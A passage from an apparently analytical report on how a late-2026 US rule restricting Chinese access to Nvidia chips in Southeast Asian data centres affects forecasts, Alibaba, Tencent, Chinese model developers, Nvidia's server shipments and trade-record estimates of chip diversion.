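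The models that worried Wood already exist. In June, Jefferies heard that companies were moving AI work from the public cloud to their own servers, and it cited GLM-5.2 as a reason they could. A company that runs the model on its own machines does not need Zhipu to have a data centre in Malaysia. The price pressure would fade gradually as better American models made GLM-5.2 less attractive, and would return if Chinese developers caught up again using domestic chips.

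The rest of Wood's case hardly depends on China's chip supply. American companies would still have borrowed heavily, and their customers would still have to pay enough to justify the spending. The rule therefore gives OpenAI and Anthropic some relief from cheap competition, perhaps for a year or so, but it doesn't settle whether their investments will be profitable. It is worse news for investors who took the July letter as a reason to buy shares in Chinese model developers, because it threatens the progress that Wood thought markets were underpricing.

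### Forecasts made after the rule

Analysts who had seen the rule mostly predicted delays. On 27 November Wei Sun, Counterpoint's principal AI analyst, said on Bloomberg Technology that US chip curbs were delaying the development of Chinese models and slowing the expansion of cloud services. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports her view alongside similar statements that Tencent and Alibaba had made to investors the week before. Her assessment is useful as an outside reading of those statements, but it should not count as independent evidence that models will be late.

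Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advisory firm deVere Group, said on 18 November that AI investors now had to watch US policy as closely as company earnings, according to *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026). This is sensible advice, but it is not a forecast, so later events could not prove it wrong.

Other analysts looked for companies that would benefit. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*, published on 1 December, describes investors buying shares across the domestic supply chain because they expected Chinese AI developers to rely more on local chips. They bought shares in makers of chipmaking equipment and memory, suppliers for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and companies in advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. Tao reported in the state-run Global Times that Chinese analysts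 expected demand for affordable AI services to speed up the switch to domestic chips.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centres could provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to Chan. If Chinese companies lost all of that computing power and tried to replace it at home, domestic chip designers would have more orders than they could easily fill.

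The weakness in the forecast is that orders become earnings only when a foundry can make the chips, and Wu expects production at T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028. The US may also tighten its controls. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said on 29 November that the government would do so if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Chinese designers would suffer if those controls extended to equipment, as Gavekal feared. The rally is poor evidence for the forecast because it overlapped with the surge in Chinese shares that followed the cabinet's statement about state-backed funds.

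### Who made the forecasts, and why that matters

Of the forecasters named so far, only Wood works in sell-side research. The others sell research, data or advice, so their reasons for making public forecasts differ from Wood's.

| Forecaster | Date of report, 2026 | Could they have read the rule? | Employer's main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Wood, Jefferies | 27 June, 28 July | No | Investment banking and share trading |
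| Gavekal Dragonomics | 13 November | No | Research for investors |
| Chelsey Tam, Morningstar | 13 November | No | Investment research and data |
| Nigel Green, deVere Group | 18 November | Yes | Financial advice |
| Neil Shah, Counterpoint | 20 November | Yes | Technology market research |
| Wei Sun, Counterpoint | 27 November | Yes | Technology market research |

None of these reports gives a target price or a percentage fall for Chinese AI shares. The three published after the rule discuss technology and policy, not the effect on share prices.

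A sell-side analyst who covers Alibaba usually publishes a forecast of each part of its revenue, its costs and its profit, so a reader can find the assumption about chips and change it. When many analysts cover the same company, the average of their forecasts, called the consensus, shows what professional investors expected at a given date. Analysts often wait for a company to give guidance before they change their numbers, so the consensus is slow to reflect a new rule.

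A striking forecast, whether optimistic or pessimistic, can bring a bank more trades, but the prospect of fees from share issues usually pushes its analysts towards optimism. For example, Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong, according to Ganglani, and a bank hoping to manage the sale would have a reason to write favourably about Chinese chips. There is no evidence that this influenced any of the forecasters in the table.

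Wood's interest is more visible. ANI reported that in June he was adding the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia to Jefferies' global portfolio of recommended shares, at 4% each, and raising its holding in Samsung by one percentage point. He argued in the same letter that cheaper tokens would lead people to use so much more AI that memory prices would rise. So he was recommending shares that depend on the AI boom while describing how it would end. The two are compatible if the end is some way off, which is presumably why he stressed timing so much.

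Independent firms have their own commercial reasons to attract attention. Subscribers pay Gavekal to spot risks early, and a financial adviser can win business from worried investors. State newspapers such as the Global Times have a political reason to print forecasts that China will adapt.

### What a 30% fall would require

Though nobody can be shown to have forecast a 30% fall, one can ask what would have to happen for the rule to cause it. A share's price is equal to two numbers multiplied together:

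- price = expected earnings per share × price-to-earnings ratio

The ratio, often called the multiple, is what investors pay for each unit of expected earnings. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn 10 yuan a share, and its shares trade at 20 times that, or 200 yuan. If the analysts cut their forecast by 15%, to 8.5 yuan, and investors become willing to pay 18% less for each yuan of earnings, or 16.4 times, the new price is 8.5 × 16.4 = 139.4 yuan. That is about 30% lower, because 0.85 × 0.82 is about 0.70. The fall is smaller than 33%, the sum of the two cuts, because the second cut applies to an already reduced number.

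By late November analysts had cut their earnings forecasts for large companies by far less than 15%. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Bubble Has Burst*, reported a 2.5% reduction from October's highs for members of the Hang Seng Tech index. Some of that reduction must have had causes other than the rule, because the companies had just missed revenue forecasts by 1.1%, the largest quarterly miss in two years, for a quarter that ended before the rule existed. With earnings down only 2.5%, the price-to-earnings multiple would have to fall by 28% for the price to fall by 30%.

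Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 53% in the latest quarter. If growth slowed to 30%, the bottom of the range in Wu's guidance, cloud revenue a year later would be roughly 15% lower than if it had kept growing at 53%. But the cloud business brings in less than a quarter of Alibaba's revenue, so the shortfall would equal only about 5% of the group's present sales. Profit could fall by a larger percentage, because a data centre costs nearly as much to run when it earns less, and domestic chips may be less efficient. Even so, the slowdown Wu described would not be enough on its own to cut the group's earnings by 15%.

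The multiple can move much further on much less news. In the simplest textbook model, a company pays out all its profit and its earnings grow at a steady rate forever. Then:

- multiple = 1 ÷ (return investors require − growth rate)

If investors require 9% a year and expect growth of 4%, the difference is 5 percentage points and the multiple is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If the difference widens to 6.1 points, the multiple falls to 16.4, which is the 18% cut in the example. The rule could plausibly have this effect because investors might demand a higher return for owning shares whose value depends on decisions in Washington, or might expect slower growth for many years. Real technology companies do not grow at a steady rate, but the model shows how a change of about one point in long-run expectations can affect a share's value more than one year of bad earnings.

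On 4 December Nanos and colleagues wrote that the supply chain and capital markets were "putting the brakes on anything related to China". This is consistent with a lower multiple, but it is a general judgement rather than a measurement.

Multiples had already fallen by much more than 18% before the rule. By late October the STAR 50's ratio of price to past earnings had dropped by about 60% from its peak, while the index had fallen by 40%. Taken at face value, those rounded figures imply that the companies' trailing 12-month earnings rose by about half during the crash. Multiples could have kept falling in November even if BIS had issued nothing, so a further fall was not necessarily an effect of the rule.

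The calculation doesn't work for a company that makes a loss, as young model developers often do, because there are no earnings to multiply. Investors have to value such a company on its sales or on profits they expect years later. A delayed model can reduce both those later profits and the chance that the company survives to earn them, which gives some support to Shah's view that start-ups will suffer most. Any single percentage for "Chinese AI shares" is also hard to defend, because the same rule could cut Tencent's earnings by a few percent but remove most of the value of a start-up that has no other business.

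## What Chinese AI companies said and planned

Alibaba and Tencent both reported quarterly results in the week the November rule appeared, so their executives had to answer investors' questions about it within days. On 19 November Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans to expand data centres around the world, and said it was still assessing the consequences, Chan reported. Alibaba did not give a figure or list the sites. A caption in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

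Most of what is known about the smaller developers comes from unnamed sources, so it deserves less weight than a company's accounts or an executive's public answer.

### Results from a quarter before the rule

Ganglani gives these figures for July to September 2026, in billions of yuan, with growth over the same quarter of 2025.

| | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 271.5 (+10%) | 207.3 (+8%) |
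| Division that includes cloud | 61.0 (+53%), AI cloud and compute | 63.6 (+9.4%), fintech and business services |
| Net profit | 64.4 (+213%) | 65.1 (+0.3%) |
| Capital spending | 50.5 (+60%) | 81.4 (+527%) |

The September quarter ended nearly seven weeks before BIS filed the rule, so these figures are useful as a baseline but cannot show the rule's effect. Alibaba's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), its announcement for the June quarter, put AI cloud and compute revenue at 48.4 billion yuan, so the business grew by about 26% in three months. Revenue from outside customers rose 64% over the year, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. Growth that fast would probably have slowed at some point even without the rule, and investors will have to allow for this when they read the next few reports.

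The accounts also suggest that Alibaba can pay for chips if it can find them. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was an outflow of 34.5 billion yuan. Alibaba attributed this to higher spending on cloud infrastructure, partly offset by customers' advance payments for cloud services, according to 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报* (2026). But it held 487.9 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September, according to 凤凰网财经's *阿里三季度财报* (2026). That would cover about fourteen more quarters of the same outflow.

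Neither company's headline figures show how much computing power it rents abroad. Capital spending is a poor guide because it normally excludes rent paid to data-centre operators, which is a running cost. Tencent's capital spending rose from about 13 billion yuan to more than its net profit. The company may have been buying ahead of tighter controls, but the general race to build AI capacity could explain the increase just as well.

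### What executives said about training and inference

On 18 November, James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company did not see an impact on its cloud business, because that business mainly runs existing models. He said Tencent could run them on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the same day that it would now take longer to train the next version of Hunyuan, the company's own model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said.

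Training needs thousands of fast chips that exchange results constantly for weeks or months, so one slow chip or connection delays the rest. Inference divides into many small jobs, which a company can spread over weaker chips in several places. According to Chan, Lau also said that everyone in China had less advanced computing power to work with, regardless of when they had started leasing or building abroad. He evidently did not expect an early start to protect companies, even though existing data centres have until 17 February to obtain a licence.

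Reports differ on whether the rule lowered Alibaba's target for cloud growth. Wu said the rule would affect the next year's products and services, and 凤凰网财经 presents his range for cloud growth as a target that the rule had lowered. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that the target for the financial year starting in April "remains" 30% to 45%, which implies that Alibaba had set it earlier. If so, the expected slowdown is not an effect of the rule.

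The two reports also differ on spending. Yicai Global reported that Wu said Alibaba was moving past its period of heaviest investment, while 凤凰网财经 reported that he placed that period in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Both were summarising a long call in Chinese, and at least one probably simplified what he said.

Wu drew a more direct link, saying the rule might force Alibaba to reduce its long-term plan for 20 gigawatts of computing capacity. Companies describe data centres by their power use, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. 凤凰网财经 took Wu's comment from another website's transcript, so the remark is weaker evidence than a statement in Alibaba's results would be.

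Alibaba kept its targets for 2030, which include $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Last quarter's cloud revenue, multiplied by four, comes to about $36 billion a year, and growing from there to $100 billion in four years takes:

- (100 ÷ 36)^(1/4) − 1 = about 29% a year

The true requirement is somewhat higher, because the $36 billion includes sales to Alibaba's own businesses. But Alibaba could come close to the target even if it grew much more slowly than it did last quarter. The investment bank Mizuho took a similar view, and raised its target price for Alibaba's US shares from $200 to $205 on the day of the results, according to 凤凰网财经. It expected the rule to slow cloud growth in the year to March 2028, but called this a delay and thought scarce computing power might support Alibaba's prices and profit margins.

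### Reported delays at the model developers

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, two people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. One of them said American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The rule had little to do with the missed date, but the same person said the rule could push the launch from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

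Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to the same report. The rule does not cut off that access entirely, because Moonshot can still rent below the threshold, operators can apply for licences, and existing data centres can continue at least until February. A one-year gap is therefore closer to Moonshot's worst case than to its forecast.

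The estimate may be optimistic if Moonshot loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Parekh writes in a later newsletter, summarising The Information, that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China, and that those chips played a vital role in training its Kimi K3 model in the summer. If Moonshot lost four-fifths of its computing power and replaced none of it, a training run would take five times as long. The estimate that the interval will only double makes sense if Moonshot expects to find other chips or train smaller models, or if much of the usual six months goes on work that needs few chips.

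Moonshot has also cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, as both Parekh and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) report. This is the nearest thing to an observed effect on a developer. The size of the order can be estimated from the rental price of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, which The Business Times put at $7.19 an hour in November:

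- one chip for a year: 7.19 × 8,760 hours = about $63,000
- chips for $150 million: 150,000,000 ÷ 63,000 = about 2,400

That is about twelve times the 200 chips of this class that a data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence. The contract may have covered fewer chips if it ran for longer than a year, or more if the price was discounted.

DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October, before the rule, that their lag behind the best American models could grow to nine months, from three to six, if distillation ended completely. Some accounts of the chip controls repeat this number without that condition. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say that Anthropic and OpenAI now give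 weaker answers to suspicious accounts. A developer that can no longer rely on distillation needs more computing power of its own, so limits on distillation and limits on chips each worsen the effect of the other.

ByteDance probably has more at stake abroad than any of these companies, given its arrangement with Aolani in Malaysia. The exemption for recommender systems should let it keep using American chips there to rank TikTok videos, but not to train its language models. It has no quarterly earnings call where investors could ask about this split. MiniMax's exposure must also mostly be inferred. As a listed company it has to disclose serious setbacks, but unlike Tencent it has no large games or advertising business to pay for a slow year.

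### Lawful ways to adapt, and what they cost

A Chinese developer can wait for the overseas operator it rents chips from to get a licence. This appears to be the cheapest option because the operator makes the application, but the developer has to disclose its ownership and plans without knowing how BIS will decide. Scheduling a long training run is also risky, because the chips may become unavailable in February. Some developers may instead bring training forward, while existing sites can still serve them.

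The rule also limits Chinese developers that train in China but serve foreign users from data centres abroad, because its threshold applies to inference as well as training. A developer with many foreign users would have to spread its service over separate data centres, each below the limit. It could instead publish its model and let foreign cloud companies run it for their own customers. The developer would then not be using the chips itself, but the cloud companies would keep most of the revenue. Sending every request to China would avoid the rule, but answers would take longer, and many foreign businesses do not want their data to go there.

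Parekh lists "proxy leases", in which another company rents the chips on a developer's behalf, among the routes still open. Above the threshold, proxy leases need a licence like any other rental, because the rule covers indirect access.

Smaller models save the most computing power. A common approximation for the work of training a language model is:

- training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

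On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), instead of GLM-5.5, which was designed with roughly 3 trillion. Training the smaller model would take about a quarter of the computing power if both used the same share of their parameters for each token and learned from the same amount of text. GLM-5.4 should have needed even less because Zhipu built it on an existing model.

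Smaller models are usually less capable. Zhipu says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, which would save a lot of computing power if customers get the same results. But American developers can also adopt good designs and apply them to larger models.

The remaining option is to use Chinese chips. Alibaba has gone furthest among the model developers because it owns T-Head. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports that it is already training its next generation of Qwen models on T-Head chips. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that current T-Head chips can fully support the training of even "ultra-large-scale" models, but Yicai Global reports that he expects this by the first quarter of 2027. The difference of a few months matters because Alibaba may lose access to some of its rented chips in February. Wu also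 had a reason to sound confident, since T-Head has confidentially applied to list its shares.

### Does the rule speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Lau and many Chinese analysts say the rule will push Chinese developers toward domestic chips. Renting abroad had let developers keep using Nvidia's chips while Beijing was blocking imports of them and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. The analysts argue that a developer that loses its rental has a much stronger reason to switch and can spend the rent on domestic chips instead. These sums are large relative to the suppliers' revenue. T-Head had annual revenue of about 10 billion yuan, or $1.5 billion, according to a machine-written summary of Alibaba's March 2026 earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Moonshot's cancelled deal alone was worth a tenth of that.

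T-Head had by then shipped 470,000 chips, more than 60% of them to customers outside Alibaba, according to the same summary. Wu presented its newer Zhenwu V900 in September and called it the most powerful AI chip in China, as reported by Chan (2026) in *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*. The V900 should enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027, according to the results statement, as reported by 程 (2026) in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*. Another chip, the J900, is to follow later in 2027. Wu expects T-Head to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, and cloud margins to improve significantly by 2028 as Alibaba buys fewer chips from others.

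The rule cannot have caused any of this progress. Designing an advanced chip takes years, and Alibaba presented the V900 two months before BIS acted. When Wu said on 19 November that domestic computing power was developing faster than expected, he was describing work done under the older controls and pressure from Beijing. To speed up development, the rule would have to lead to something more, such as larger orders or earlier production.

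Extra orders will not help much in the short run if Chinese factories are already selling all they can make. Wu told investors that demand for computing power still exceeded supply. Chinese foundries cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so they need more steps to make comparable chips and tend to lose more of them to defects. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of it, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. More money can pay for new Chinese foundries and memory plants, but these take years to build.

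Nvidia's chips provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's this year, according to Parekh. This compares Nvidia's worldwide sales with those of one Chinese supplier, so it overstates the gap between the computing power available in the two countries. It is still a fair measure of how little Huawei could do to replace Nvidia quickly.

Individual chips differ less. When Huawei announced its Ascend 950 series in September 2025, it gave a speed of 2,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, against about 15,000 trillion for the Nvidia chips in a GB300 rack. On these advertised figures:

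- Ascend chips needed to match one Nvidia chip: 15,000 ÷ 2,000 = 7.5
- Ascend chips needed to replace Moonshot's Indonesian order: 2,400 × 7.5 = 18,000

Huawei and Alibaba both sell systems that link many weaker chips to work as one machine. China has the electricity to run them, but each additional chip takes up factory capacity and memory, which are in short supply.

The Institute for Progress expected overseas data centres to provide a third of China's AI computing power. To replace that third, China would need 50% more domestic computing power than the Institute forecast. The shortage should be worst in 2027, before T-Head's production has fully expanded. It may last longest for smaller developers, because Alibaba intends to reserve T-Head's best chips for its own models and its closest partners.

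The rule may do more to change which chips Chinese developers write software for. Most of them have built their training programs around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to Huawei's or T-Head's chips means rewriting code and finding new faults in the middle of expensive training runs. Developers had little reason to do that work while they could rent Nvidia chips in Johor. Once a developer has switched, it has less reason to go back if Washington relaxes the rule, and the tools it has improved make switching easier for the next company.

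## What shipments, orders and trade records show

A week after the November rule took effect, the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop delivering servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. This is the clearest early sign of the rule affecting physical goods. Dell and Supermicro, two American companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips, told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment (*Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026).

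Nanos and colleagues credit the news to Chosun Biz, a South Korean business site, but most other accounts trace it to the Financial Times. The details are the same, so the two versions are probably one piece of evidence. Two days later, in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, a senior industry insider said Nvidia had notified Dell, Supermicro and other partners of a suspension because of the new BIS rules. That person may have read the earlier report, so the confirmation is only partly independent.

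The Financial Times could not establish whether the halt was temporary. Yicai's insider and the South Korean newspaper Financial News both said it was, but neither gave an end date. If Nvidia is waiting for licences, the halt could last until BIS decides on them, and buyers could get their servers at very different times.

### Whether the halt goes further than the rule

Much of the halt is ordinary compliance, because a supplier without a five-country licence now has to stop most of these shipments. Nvidia would be going further than the law requires if it also held back servers for American cloud companies, which are exempt, or shipments already on their way when the rule took effect, some of which may still arrive until 21 December. It is unclear from the reports whether Nvidia made exceptions, because they refer to buyers in the four countries generally. The reported halt leaves out Brazil,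 which the rule covers, possibly because Nvidia had few Brazilian orders to stop.

US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder and two employees in March over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. By July, under pressure from Washington, Nvidia had tightened its checks and excluded more than half of its previous customers in Asia, though they could reapply if they made changes. The buyers who lost their deliveries in November therefore probably included companies that had passed the stricter checks, which suggests that the halt was a response to the licence requirement more than to doubts about particular customers.

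Cloud companies complained that they did not know how to comply. An executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply "while the 90-day clock is ticking" and called the result "sheer chaos", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. The 90-day grace period, which ends on 17 February, covers only existing data centres with large Chinese tenants, so it does not apply to a new server for a Malaysian company. An operator with Chinese tenants and racks on order may need separate licences to keep serving its tenants and to receive its racks.

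The Free Press Journal also reported that some people in the industry had hoped Huang's return would bring looser enforcement. The news of the halt came three days after Nvidia reinstated him.

### Where an order stops and who pays

Nvidia relies on Dell, Supermicro, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and others to build its servers. These companies sell to data-centre operators directly or through intermediaries, as Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) explains. A missing licence can therefore stop an order after several companies have spent money on it.

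Suppose a Malaysian neocloud has ordered 100 GB300 racks for a data centre in Johor. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia sells them to a server maker, which assembles and tests the racks. If these steps all happen outside the five countries, none of them needs the five-country licence. The order stops when the finished racks are due to leave for Malaysia.

Nvidia may lose little at this point. It normally records a sale when it delivers chips to the server maker, so it may already have counted the revenue. The server maker has a finished rack worth several million dollars and needs another buyer. It should be able to find one while demand for AI chips exceeds supply, although a rack built to one customer's specifications may need changes.

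Nvidia fared much worse with the H20, because it had designed the chip for China and had few other customers for it. When the US government banned H20 sales in 2025, Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory, according to The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*. It later asked Chinese buyers of the H200 to pay in full before delivery, which moved the risk of a blocked import onto them. The payment terms for the halted Southeast Asian orders are not public. If those buyers paid large deposits, they may have to wait for refunds as well as for servers.

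The operator has probably already paid for a building, a power connection and cooling equipment. Its lost income can be estimated from the rental price of $7.19 an hour for one of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are close relatives of the chips in these racks:

- chips in the order: 100 racks × 72 = 7,200
- rent for a day: 7,200 × 7.19 × 24 = about $1.24 million
- rent for 90 days: about $112 million

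This is close to the maximum rent the operator could lose, since it assumes customers would use every chip around the clock at November's price. Long contracts are usually cheaper, and some customers would have started renting late. But while Dell can send the racks to Texas, a neocloud with one data centre has no other business to cover even half that loss.

The tenant does not pay for chips it never receives, so it mainly loses time, but it may also leave. ByteDance could drop its planned leases from Aolani, the Singapore-based cloud company, and some bankers have reportedly stopped issuing credit to that project. Even if BIS later approves a delayed shipment, the customer may cancel because it has made other plans.

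Moonshot's $150 million deal in Indonesia is the only cancellation so far with both a named customer and a price. ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani involves far more hardware, worth roughly $2.5 billion, but as of the late-November reports its cancellation was only threatened, so adding the two together as lost business would be a mistake.

Malaysia also makes servers, which further complicates some orders. Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn both have significant production there, according to the market research firm TrendForce, which cites Taiwan's Economic Daily News. Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024. Supermicro started shipping from new capacity in Johor by the end of 2024. Chips may therefore enter Malaysia and leave again in servers bound for Texas or Frankfurt. Under the rule's general terms, Supermicro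 can import the chips without the five-country licence because it is American, while Wiwynn appears to need one unless another exclusion applies. If Wiwynn has to wait, the rule could delay servers for customers with no connection to China or Southeast Asia.

### What Nvidia told investors

Nvidia reported its quarterly results on 17 November, one day after BIS filed the rule and nine days before news of the halt. Revenue for the quarter, which ended on 25 October, was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia put data-centre revenue at $107.6 billion. These figures are a baseline from before the rule, as are Alibaba's and Tencent's accounts for the same period.

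Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January is more useful. The company expected revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%. It assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products sold to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The summary lists no similar assumption for Southeast Asia. Nvidia's managers knew about the rule when they published the forecast, so they presumably expected either to keep most of the region's sales or to sell the same chips elsewhere. But they had seen the text only a day earlier and may not have worked out its effects.

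Nvidia could lose nearly $3.9 billion in revenue in the quarter (3% of $130 billion) and still be within its forecast, so a fairly large disruption in Malaysia might never be visible in its headline results.

The forecast is also less impressive than it looks, because the January quarter has an extra week:

- October quarter: $115.8 billion ÷ 13 weeks = $8.9 billion a week
- January quarter: $130 billion ÷ 14 weeks = $9.3 billion a week

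Nvidia's weekly revenue would grow by about 4%, after total revenue grew by 20% in the previous quarter. This slowdown might be an effect of the rule, but limited supply or ordinary caution could explain it equally well. The company had also just lost its chief executive.

Neoclouds are probably most exposed to the halt. Nvidia's filing groups AI clouds with industrial and enterprise customers. Nvidia's revenue from this group nearly tripled over the year to $47.5 billion, compared with $60.1 billion from hyperscalers. The summary does not break down either figure by region.

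Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027, to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). It also increased its commitments to buy from suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. Nvidia would be unlikely to do that if it expected the rule to leave it with many unsold chips.

The Free Press Journal reported a much larger figure for the region, $104 billion of 2025 revenue at Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary, up 72%. That is roughly half of Nvidia's worldwide revenue that year, but it is a poor measure of what the halt puts at risk. Singapore plainly did not install half of the world's Nvidia chips. A company can route its invoice through Singapore for a server that goes from Taiwan to Texas, and the subsidiary also records some revenue from Taiwan and China.

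### Selling the chips again

Nanos and colleagues write that operators that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. They do not name any seller or give a quantity or price, so their account is evidence that some operators want to leave the business, but it does not show how many.

An operator that has ordered racks but not received them may be able to give up its place in the queue or ask the server maker to deliver to someone else. Installed chips are harder to sell. If a Malaysian operator sells its racks to another Malaysian company, the sale is likely to count as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence for the same reason as a new shipment. The easiest buyers are therefore American cloud companies, which are exempt from that licence and can ask for a discount if they know the seller has few alternatives.

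The rental price suggests that the chips are still valuable. An operator could also keep them and look for tenants from elsewhere, which would remove the need for a remote-access licence. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert interviewed by Yicai Global, expects operators in the region to look beyond Chinese customers. He also expects some to adopt other chips, including Chinese ones, though he thinks those need time to mature. An operator that chooses to sell may doubt it can find new tenants quickly enough, or may need cash because lenders have suspended loans to its project.

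### How SemiAnalysis reads the trade records

Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis on 4 December, valued the trade concerned at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The figure comes from public trade statistics, and they say many of the goods were direct imports into China. It excludes chips that Malaysian companies own and rent out remotely, which are the main subject of the remote-access requirement. It does not measure the business that the rule has stopped, although it appears just after their description of the halted orders, attempted sales and suspended loans.

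The $11 billion is therefore mostly an estimate of servers that had already moved during 2026, not a count of orders waiting in Dell's warehouses. It is relevant to diversion, which BIS gave as its reason for choosing the five countries, and it gives some idea of how much trade the new checks could interrupt. Adding it to the nearly $12 billion of chips in the Megaspeed records could count the same servers twice.

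The estimate starts from a mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese trade records. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Such a gap usually arises because an importing country records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it sent them. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and later to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia, but China reports an import from Taiwan.

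The ratio of 75 is high partly because Taiwan's direct exports are small. If Taiwan sent China $100 million of servers directly and another $7.4 billion of Taiwanese servers arrived through other countries, China would record $7.5 billion, or 75 times Taiwan's figure. If direct exports were $500 million instead, the same indirect trade would give a ratio of about 16. The dollar gap is more informative than the ratio, but even the gap shows only that servers reached China through other places, which ordinary servers can do legally.

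Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that mismatches are normal and that the customs category includes general-purpose servers, which US controls on AI chips do not cover. They base the rest of their argument on price.

### What an average value of $400,000 implies

The recorded value of the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averages $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. An ordinary server costs far less, so Nanos and colleagues conclude that the shipments must include many AI chips. A server holding eight of Nvidia's advanced chips costs roughly $400,000. Nanos and colleagues write that only one type of chip has that unit price, but no single Nvidia chip costs that much.

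How many AI machines the average implies depends on what customs officers count as one unit. Take an average of $400,000 and suppose that an ordinary server costs $15,000. The share of AI machines is then:

- share of units = (400,000 − 15,000) ÷ (price of AI machine − 15,000)

The prices below are rough assumptions for illustration.

| AI machine counted as one unit | Assumed price | Share of units | Share of value |
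|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight chips | $450,000 | about 89% | over 99% |
| Rack with 72 chips | $4 million | about 10% | about 97% |

AI servers make up almost all of the value in both cases, though they are nearly all of the units in the first and only one in ten in the second. This is the strongest part of SemiAnalysis's argument, because its conclusion about money holds even if its estimate of the mix of servers is far off.

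This inference can still be wrong if an exporter declares a full rack of 27 ordinary servers as one unit, because that unit is worth about $405,000 but contains no AI chips. An analyst would need the individual declarations, or at least the weight of the goods, to rule this out. The average value rose sharply in 2026, which could reflect more AI servers but also a change from shipping single servers to shipping complete racks.

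At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if every server held eight. That is about ninety times the size of Moonshot's cancelled order. The true number of chips could be well below this if the $11 billion includes many ordinary servers, which contain no AI chips.

Nanos and colleagues also note that the average is higher than for servers going to the United States, and infer that this route carries more AI chips. But a higher average shows only that AI machines make up a larger share of the trade or that the machines are bigger. The United States could still receive many more AI machines.

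### The parts that outsiders cannot check

SemiAnalysis uses a second method in a model it sells to subscribers. The firm estimates how many AI chips leave the factories and subtracts those it can find in data centres outside China. It concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

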